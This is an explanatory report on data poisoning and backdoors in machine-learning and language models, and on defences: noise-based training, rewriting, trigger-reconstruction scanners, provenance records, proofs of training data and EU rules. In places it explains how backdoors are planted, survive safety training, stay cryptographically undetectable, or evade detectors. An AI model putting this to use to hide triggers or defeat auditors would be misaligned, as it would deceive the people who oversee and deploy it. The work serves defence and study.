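Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. It also limits poisoning, since a model that hardly depends on any single example can't depend much on a single poisoned one. Leaving aside a small extra term in most practical versions, the definition requires that

P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it)

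for every possible outcome of training. Here ε is the strength of the privacy guarantee, not a poison rate, and smaller values are stricter.

For n poisoned examples, the factor becomes e^(nε). Suppose training would produce some harmful behaviour 1% of the time without poison, and ε is 0.1. The chance is then at most 1.1% with one poisoned example, 2.7% with ten, and 55% with 40. From 47 onwards the limit is above 100%, so there is no guarantee. To keep the limit below 50% with 250 poisoned examples, ε would have to be under 0.016, which would usually require so much noise that the model would learn little.

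The usual training method clips each example's gradient to a length limit C and adds random noise at every step. The noise partly cancels out over many steps, but the poisoned examples keep pushing in the same direction. If the noise at each step is about as large as C, it adds up to roughly 100C on any one weight over 10,000 steps. If 250 poisoned examples all push fully on the trigger weight, they contribute up to 250C and can still plant the backdoor. With the same settings, 20 honest records of a rare disease contribute only 20C, which is too little to stand out from the noise, so the model would not learn the disease.

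Trainers sometimes clip gradients and add noise without aiming for a formal guarantee. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) tested this on models that predict the movements of nearby vehicles for self-driving cars. The defence clipped gradients that looked abnormal and added noise to them. Even with the best settings, it lowered the attack's success by at most 6%, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time on both models.

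### Guarantees based on when data appeared

Partition voting and differential privacy weaken as the amount of poison grows, and a web attacker can often easily add more. In 2023, Wenxiao Wang and Soheil Feizi proposed measuring an attack instead by how long before training it began and how long it lasted.

A simple version trains one model on each month's data and uses the answer with the most votes. With 24 monthly models, an attacker active for three months can corrupt at most three votes, however many documents he posts. Each corrupted vote can cut the leading answer's margin by at most two, so an answer that leads by at least seven votes is safe.

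The trainer needs reliable dates for this, and an attacker can easily put a false date on a web page. The date on which a crawler saved the page is harder to fake. Even then, the method offers little protection against a propaganda network that publishes for years. It also suppresses correct new information. When a country elects a new president, only the latest models have been trained on the news, and the older ones outvote them, just as they would outvote models poisoned by a recent attack.

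### Filters and duplicates

The quality filters that language-model developers already use offer limited protection. In Graf and colleagues' test, these filters removed honest comments almost as often as planted ones.

Deduplication helps when an attacker reuses the same text. Removing exact copies would leave only 40 of the texts that Graf and colleagues used to plant a preference for one company over another. It also removes little rare honest data, which by definition has few copies. But an attacker can vary every document, as Hu and colleagues did.

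### Rewriting examples before fine-tuning

A trainer can also have a language model rewrite every example to try to remove the trigger or the harmful content. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tests this for fine-tuning. For each example, the trainer finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones and prompts the model to write a safe version, using those texts as a guide. The trainer then fine-tunes on only the rewritten examples.

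They tested five backdoors on four chat models with one billion to eight billion weights. Each dataset had 800 examples, half of them poisoned, which is a much higher share than most attackers could manage. The table shows attack success rates averaged over all the models and backdoors:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples as a guide | 30.7% |
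| Rewriting with safety instructions only | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words as the finished model writes | 49.0% |
| CROW, which changes the fine-tuning method | 68.6% |

Halloran and Bhatt describe their method as 51% better than earlier backdoor defences and 25.7% better than other kinds of rewriting. These are relative improvements, not percentage points. The backdoors still worked in nearly a third of cases, ranging from 16.5% on one model to 44.6% on another.

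The method also helped against poison without a trigger. Mixing 100 harmful examples into a set of 5,000 raised the models' average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 13.1% to 69.1%. Guided rewriting held the rate to 31.1%, still more than twice the original. Plain paraphrasing reduced it only to 61.9%, because a paraphrase keeps the harmful meaning that this attack relies on.

Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that harmless examples make a harmless rewrite more likely. But the proof assumes that the rewriting model treats such examples as evidence of harmless intent, which is most of what has to be proved, and it doesn't establish how large the improvement will be.

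Rewriting took little extra time. In one test, fine-tuning and answering the test prompts took 4.7 minutes without rewriting and 6.5 minutes with rewriting included. The computation required needn't rule it out for pretraining either, since DatologyAI and NVIDIA already rephrase trillions of tokens.

To check for lost quality, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean instruction dataset and fine-tuned the same four models on it. Average scores on seven standard tests rose slightly for three models and stayed the same for the fourth. Those tests cover reasoning, general knowledge and following instructions, so they wouldn't reveal the loss of unusual material. Halloran and Bhatt tell the rewriting model that an attacker has tampered with the text, whether or not that is true, and ask it for a short, safe version. A clean example about treating an overdose or finding a security flaw could easily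 lose the details that made it useful.

All five backdoors were existing attacks triggered by words or phrases, such as a stated year, and none was designed to survive rewriting. An attacker who knew about the defence could use a topic as the trigger, or plant a false claim that a faithful rewrite would preserve. The trainer also has to trust the rewriting model, which in this experiment was a publicly available model that somebody had modified to stop it refusing requests.

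## Can a finished model be shown to be free of backdoors?

Filtering, voting and rewriting all require the training data or control of the training run. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository, or pays a contractor to build one, usually has only the weights and some test data of their own.

Ordinary security software covers one of the risks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can put malware in a model's files, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code, and recommends scanning for it. A malware scanner can't detect a backdoor learned in training, because the backdoor is a pattern in the weights rather than malicious code.

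### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), look for the shortcut that a backdoor creates in an image classifier. It normally takes a large change to make a network classify pictures of every other sign as "speed limit". If the network has a backdoor with that target, a small sticker is enough. Their method has three steps:

1. Pick a label and search for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to pictures from all the other classes.
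2. Repeat the search for every label.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches. If one is much smaller than the rest, its label is probably the attacker's target, and the patch approximates the trigger.

Let δ(i) be the size of the smallest patch for label i. If the attacker's trigger T has target t, then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i

The left-hand inequality holds because the trigger is a patch that works. The right-hand one is assumed because attackers prefer small triggers that people won't notice. For one backdoored traffic-sign network, the median patch size was 64.5, with a typical spread of 13.2. The patch for one label measured 16.1, or 3.65 spreads below the median.

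The defender needs some correctly labelled pictures, and most labels must be free of backdoors, or small patches will look normal. Comparing patch sizes also means little for a classifier with only two labels. The search may not find an unusually small patch if the trigger is spread over the whole picture. A trigger that works only on pictures from one class may not change how the model classifies pictures from the others, and Wang and colleagues propose a separate version of the search for this case.

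### Why language models are harder to search

A classifier with 43 labels needs 43 searches, but a language model can answer with any text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token answers, and the number of possible triggers is also vast. The search is also less efficient for text than for pictures, because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a whole word at once.

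The size of the trigger is also a poor clue to whether a model has a backdoor. A user can get a clean chatbot to write almost any sentence with a short prompt, so a short input that produces an alarming output may just be an instruction.

### Making a model reproduce its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, get the candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the team found that backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner works as follows:

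1. **Extraction.** It gives the model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
2. **Recurring fragments.** It groups similar outputs and keeps pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Scoring.** It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and calculates a score.
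4. **Testing.** It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers drastically.

The score is the average over several questions of

γA + δH + ζD

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A measures attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the question draws little on a trigger placed before it, so A is low. H is mainly the unpredictability of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. D is the log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate, and a trigger makes that answer unlikely. A real trigger should therefore have a low score.

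In the main test, 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion weights had a backdoor that made them repeat one hostile sentence. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. In one of those, the reconstructed trigger didn't resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

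Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on some of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor described in its prompt. It needed the target behaviour as an input.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Trigger in the Haystack | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
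| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

(BAIT's percentages can't come from 6 or 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so its test set may have been slightly different.)

The 36 successes cover a narrow range of cases, because all 41 models had the same trigger and hostile sentence and differed only in the base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The team assumed that attackers plant backdoors through fine-tuning, and trained its own models until they stopped improving. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents just once, during pretraining, may not have memorised them well enough to reproduce them.

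A defender can use the scanner to find candidates without knowing the attacker's target, but the final test depends on what the defender thinks to measure. For insecure code, the team used a program that detects security flaws. A backdoor that slanted answers about a politician would need a different test.

The scanner also benefits when a backdoor responds to inexact versions of its trigger. In the smallest models, one of the trigger's five tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner could succeed by reconstructing only part of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, but they didn't test this or triggers that vary with context.

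### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't rely on memorised poison. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal features on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. They then compare the two on new prompts. The score for prompt x is

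Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

where rₗ and sₗ are the features of the copy and the suspect at layer l. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy didn't learn.

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. One suspect model had a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, but not by the subject alone. The group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups could have guessed the trigger from these two.

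The method ranks groups instead of giving a verdict, so it has no hit rate or false-alarm rate as a scanner does. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. Some of the 518 groups were deliberately close to a trigger, which probably raised the scores. Marking the top 5% would give the auditor about 26 groups to read for any model, whether or not it has a backdoor.

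An auditor who doesn't have the trigger depends on related prompts to reveal it, and these didn't always stand out. For two of the four backdoors the researchers built, the trigger scored 10.4 and 7.7 standard deviations above normal, but related prompts scored only 0.5 and 0.9. Triggers that are arbitrary strings or passwords are even harder to find, because no ordinary prompt is close to them in meaning. The Microsoft scanner is better suited to those, provided the model memorised its poisoned training data. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried that scanner's approach on one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

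They also simulated an attacker who knows about the comparison and trains the suspect model to keep its features close to those of the public model. They conclude that this attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but in one setting the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518. Many attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time if it were much harder to find. The test covered only this backdoor, and all the suspect models had seven to nine billion weights.

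*Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a research post on a forum, also tried to reconstruct triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that it is a certain year. Its methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Other detectors monitor a model while people use it. One kind is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal features. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected imminent bad behaviour in controlled experiments with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Researchers could build some of these probes from pairs of generic statements, without knowing the trigger.

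Such a probe can stop a harmful answer, but it can detect a backdoor only when someone presents the trigger. A month without detections could mean that the model is clean or that the attacker hasn't used the trigger yet. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) instead checks whether answers drift in meaning from a normal baseline. It claims 92.5% accuracy with no false positives and calls the system "production-ready", but leaves tests on more models and other kinds of backdoor to future work.

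### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical detector can exist for some backdoors, as long as standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Detectors so far have failed because of particular triggers or training methods, which a better detector might be able to handle.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell a service that gets any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as changing the last few digits of the amount requested. The bank can test the classifier as much as it likes.

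One construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats most of the application as the message and the last few digits of certain entries as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer, and otherwise the classifier works normally.

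An ordinary application will practically never contain a valid signature by chance. If a signature is 256 bits long and only one is valid for each message, a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. Any search that did better than guessing would amount to forging a signature. The bank can't learn from examples either, because a signature for one application doesn't work on another.

This construction works with any classifier, but the guarantee holds only if the bank can do no more than submit inputs and see the answers. A bank that examines the weights might notice the signature check, though it still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

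Another construction remains hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random and never trained. The output is the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the random numbers from a special distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding a secret vector k to any input then changes each gᵢ·x by almost exactly a half, give or take a whole number. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign and so does the answer.

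The attacker can run the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random number generator. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. But this backdoor is easier to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after k is added can recover k by subtraction and use it on any input.

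Both constructions require control of the training run, either to build in the signature check or to choose the random numbers. A person who only posts web pages or labels examples can do neither, so the proofs don't show that poisoning through data alone can be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues conjecture that such strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", citing the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues. That method works only when there is enough poison to stand out, and it requires the training data, so someone who has only the weights can't use it.

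The stronger construction also doesn't cover today's language models, because their training changes all the layers. Whether a hidden backdoor of this type could survive that training is an open question. Goldwasser and colleagues write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions, but they have proved this for an auditor who has the weights only in the case of a few simple networks. That proof is still enough to rule out a detector that works on every model.

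### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer that can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could still try to remove one, most obviously by fine-tuning the model on clean data. However, the BadNets backdoor and some of the language-model backdoors described earlier survived such fine-tuning.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can convert any network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever data the customer uses. The new network stores its weights with enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect, so every gradient is zero. But a customer who found that fine-tuning changed nothing would surely be suspicious.

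A method called Fine-Pruning deletes the neurons that matter least on ordinary inputs, since a neuron that detects a trigger should be inactive most of the time. Wang and colleagues found that the method rapidly reduced the performance of one traffic-sign network, so the network evidently used the deleted neurons to recognize signs.

A backdoor is easier to remove once defenders have reconstructed its trigger. Wang and colleagues use the reconstructed patch to find the neurons it activates, then prune those neurons or block inputs that activate them. They can also make the network unlearn the trigger by training it on pictures that carry the patch but are labeled correctly.

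In language models, a backdoor can be hard to remove even when its trigger is known. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for reading trigger words from the weights of a 360-million-parameter model. With two of its three reference settings, the method recovered part of the trigger for all six designs tested. With the third, it recovered part of the trigger for four designs and returned a decoy word for the other two. Deleting the direction of one word fragment from the weights left the backdoor working and reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, because ordinary words share much of that direction.

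Safety training can also fail to remove a backdoor. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors they had trained into language models survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which means finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them, made the backdoors harder to detect.

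Later work has had more success with specialised methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes targeted latent adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour by altering the model's internal features, so the defender does not have to find a prompt that causes it. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without the defender knowing the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its trigger, which the defender can use against the backdoor.

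The experimenters in these studies knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked, but a customer wouldn't know what to test. If suspicious prompts stop producing bad answers after the treatment, the backdoor may be gone, or it may now respond only to the exact trigger.

A customer can also leave the backdoor in place and add noise to the inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the model on many randomly noised copies of an input and averages the answers, so that inputs closer together than a chosen distance σ get nearly the same result. The defence neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than σ, including the undetectable ones. But a larger σ makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses bigger changes.

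### What a clean result means

A vendor who reports that a model passed its checks could be making any of three claims, which need very different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| We found no backdoor | The name of the test, with its hit rate and false-alarm rate on models like this one |
| The model has no backdoor of a stated kind | A search of every possibility of that kind, or a proof |
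| The model is clean | A proof that covers every input and every harmful behaviour |

How much a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on how closely real backdoors resemble those used to test the scanner. Suppose 1% of the models in a repository have a backdoor. The Microsoft scanner missed five of 41 backdoored models, so if real backdoors are like those, a clean scan lowers the chance that a particular model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. If the scanner can't detect half of real backdoors because they are of a different kind, the chance falls only to about 0.56%.

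False alarms matter as well. A scanner that raises no alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 21% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 200 false alarms in a repository with 990 clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which a cautious scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" but also raised false alarms on all five clean ones, labelling them "suspicious".

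Brute force can sometimes prove that a model lacks a specific kind of backdoor. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an auditor could try every one-token trigger in front of each of the 27 simple questions that Bullwinkel and colleagues used, which would take 864,000 runs. If no trigger changed the answers, the model would have no such backdoor for those questions. Two-token triggers would take about 28 billion runs, and the result would still not cover other questions or triggers placed elsewhere in the prompt.

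No published method appears able to prove that a large language model is free of backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues warn people who use their detector that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

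## What can replace trust between data providers and trainers?

A customer who can't prove that a model is clean can ask for evidence about its history, such as who supplied the data and what the trainer did with it. Most of this evidence shows where the data came from or which program ran, but much less of it shows that the data were harmless.

### Signed records of origin

Provenance is a record of where data came from and who has changed it. Digital signatures make this record hard to forge, because a provider's signature on the hash of a file stops matching if anyone changes the file.

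The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The report recommends that providers digitally sign the original data and that anyone who revises the data sign the revision. The trainer should keep everything in an append-only ledger, where new entries can't overwrite old ones. If the ledger fails its certificate check before a training run, the trainer should abort the run and audit the database.

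A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key approved those exact bytes. An annotator who poisons his own examples can sign them like any others. Similarly, the agencies concede that content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to pictures and other media, give context but can't establish whether the content is true.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to finished models. The trainer signs claims about the datasets, code, software versions, settings, processors and logs of a training run. The signature covers the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach the claims to a different model. The customer still has to trust that the trainer's claims are true.

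Records are often missing for data already in use. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. A language model can help fill in missing records, but it may invent them.

Web pages are harder still, because there is usually no trusted original to sign. The agencies suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker who controls only one website, but the Pravda network has about 90. The rule would also discard accurate material on subjects that few people write about. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web data themselves not to use it "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented". CPO Magazine, a trade publication, considers the advice practical for smaller, single-purpose systems,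 in contrast to large language models.

### Vetting, contracts and liability

A trainer can check who a vendor's staff are and write penalties for sabotage into the contract. How well the penalties deter sabotage depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a saboteur stands to gain $50,000 and the trainer has a 1% chance of catching him. If he cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to deter him. A large vendor might be able to pay that, but an individual annotator couldn't.

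The agencies say buyers should "strongly consider" requiring a formal certificate that datasets and models are free from "known compromised data". A vendor who has never looked for poison could honestly sign such a certificate, so a contract should also specify which checks the vendor must run. Alston & Bird (2025), a US law firm, summarised the guidance for clients and advised them to audit existing AI projects and update their incident-response plans.

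A trainer has no contract with the anonymous author of a web page. Even when the poisoner is known, the law may be unclear. Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, an article in a Spanish newspaper, raises the unsettled question of whether artists who poison their own pictures would be liable if the altered model harmed someone else.

Strict vetting would also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who writes good articles in her spare time in a language with few speakers can't offer a warranty or pay for an audit. If trainers accepted only certified suppliers, models would learn more from large publishers and data vendors and less from people like her.

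### Tracing poison after the harm

Trainers who keep their data and logs can investigate an attack afterwards. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) describes poison forensics, which traces bad behaviour in a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. With signed records, the trainer could then identify the supplier and remove everything else that supplier had sent.

An investigation can start only after somebody notices the harm. The real attacks that NIST lists were on systems that kept learning from new data, and at least some were easy to notice. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than a day. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted slightly varied versions of a ransomware file to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify that ransomware family. But if only the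 attacker uses a backdoor, investigators might never see a bad answer that they could trace.

### Proofs of training data

Logs and signed claims are the trainer's own account of training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) studies how to check that account. The trainer gives a verifier the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier tests whether that data produced those weights.

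Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and hardware noise means that the final weights wouldn't match exactly. Choi and colleagues use cheaper tests:

1. Check the seed, the number from which software generates the random choices in training. The trainer has to compute it from the data as s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r), where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins the pieces together and r is a random number the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.
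2. Look for recent memories. For example d and checkpoint W, the verifier computes M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d). This should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d.
3. Retrain suspicious segments. The verifier starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared data and gets Ŵᵢ. The segment passes if ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ is small compared with how far the weights moved during the segment.

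The seed prevents a dishonest trainer from claiming starting weights that were already close to the final ones, or from designing examples to push the weights wherever he likes. Changing one bit of one example changes both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so he can't plan the examples around known weights.

The main experiments trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights in 18 segments of 1,000 steps each. The tests detected a simulated trainer who had spliced two runs together, because the weights jumped at the join and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. They also detected fake checkpoints made by blending real ones.

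Secret additions were harder to catch. Choi and colleagues enlarged one segment by 50% with similar text, or by 5% with computer code. The memory test missed both because a verifier can't test examples it doesn't have. But the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and retraining the segment revealed the difference.

The seed and memory tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training run when the verifier samples 1% of the data. Retraining one of the 18 segments would add about 5.6%.

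Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors, because the additions can be too small. Each step of their GPT-2 run processed 491,520 tokens, so all 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would fit into one of its 18,000 steps. A verifier who retrained one segment at random would have a 1 in 18 chance of even picking the segment that contained that step.

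A more basic limit for data poisoning is that the proof only guards against a trainer who lies about the data. A trainer who has unknowingly collected 250 poisoned web pages will declare them and pass every test. The proof still helps investigators, because they know they are searching the right dataset.

The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model's behaviour generates the data during training and the trainer can't compute a seed from them beforehand. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the reverse task, showing that a model was *not* trained on certain data, as another open problem.

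An earlier scheme gives reason for caution. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) used checkpoints to show that someone had done the work of training a model. A year later, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented repeatable ways to fake the evidence with little compute, and concluded that a provably robust version would need a better theory of how deep networks learn. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if a trainer can produce two valid records for one model, the model appears both to have trained and not to have trained on the same examples. Choi and colleagues' tests address the attacks published by 2023 but are not proven to work against new ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that the verifier does have one advantage, because the trainer must commit to a record before knowing which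 checks the verifier will run.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because the verifier sees the data, code and weights, which are a developer's most valuable assets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license data to developers and check how they used it, predicts that developers will hesitate for commercial reasons. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, with the trainer disclosing only hashes beforehand.

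### Checks on rented and volunteer machines

A trainer who rents computers needs to know whether the operator ran the right program. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. It issues a signed statement identifying the program it loaded. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares enclaves with three other approaches. The table takes the overhead of cryptographic proofs from *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026).

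| Check | What the trainer must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | The chipmaker and the design of the enclave | Fairly low |
| Several operators repeat the work and settle disputes | That at least one is honest | At least double the computation |
| Replaying parts of the run from checkpoints | That the sample catches any cheating | A fraction of the run |
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography | 518 to 4,200 times the training time, for logistic regression |

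At those rates, proving one hour of training would take 22 to 175 days, and logistic regression is far simpler than a language model. Such proofs also suit neural networks badly because most proof systems need exact arithmetic, while training uses rounded numbers (*Game of Coding*, 2026).

Rounding also complicates recomputation. In single-precision arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because rounding drops the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how the resulting small differences can build up into different weights. Operators can switch off the features that cause this or round intermediate results to a common value. Otherwise the checker has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can try to keep malicious changes within that tolerance.

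In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an untrusted graphics processor does the training, while an enclave recomputes randomly chosen steps and stops the run if the results differ too much. If the enclave checked 1% of steps, it would have a 95% chance of catching an operator who tampered noticeably with 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who tampered with a single step.

In federated learning, an enclave on each device could show that participants ran the agreed training program. That would rule out crafted updates but not poisoned data. *Atlas* (2025), which combines signed provenance records with trusted hardware, leaves federated learning and training across several machines to future work.

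### What the guidance and the law require

US agencies offer advice, and the EU has passed binding rules that don't apply yet.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Force | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security* | Organisations that use AI, especially US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure | Advice | Signatures, a provenance ledger, certificates from suppliers |
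| NIST's taxonomy | People who build, secure or manage AI systems | Voluntary | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Companies responsible for high-risk AI systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Data-governance practices, including the origin of data |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | The same | The same | Security measures suited to the risk |

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that these organisations "are encouraged" to review the advice. NIST likewise calls its taxonomy "voluntary guidance".

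The agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison when there are few poisoned examples, but results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that this gives little protection against a simple backdoor.

The EU's high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, data governance for these systems must cover "data collection processes and the origin of data", along with annotation, labelling and cleaning. Datasets must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".

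The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It requires technical measures, "where appropriate", against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" and against tampering with pre-trained components.

Neither article requires proof that a model has no backdoor. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, calls for documented error rates and robustness test reports. The German engineering association VDE treats a data management report as the central proof of compliance. The EU's research centre, JRC (2023), noted that companies could compensate for a model's weaknesses with protections elsewhere in the system, but that some high-risk systems using emerging technologies might be unable to comply.

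The original Act would have applied in full by August 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the amended dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

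These articles cover high-risk systems, so training a general chatbot on web text doesn't bring it under them. They do apply to a company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model, even though the company may never have seen most of that model's training data. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### What developers have published

Open developers come closest to letting outsiders check their data. EleutherAI published checkpoints and the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models, which let Choi and colleagues test for memorization in models they hadn't trained. Reports such as those on Olmo 3 and Nemotron describe many of the data sources, but even a detailed description doesn't prove that the data produced the released weights. No developer of a large commercial model appears to have published a proof of training data or an independent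 audit for poisoned data.

According to ExecutiveGov, the US military is already adopting commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, although the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for secure-by-design systems in national security.

Customers can also limit what an untrusted model can do. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to reduce the harm from outputs that an attacker controls. For example, the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned could do little with the attacker's command if the computer they ran on blocked connections to unknown servers.
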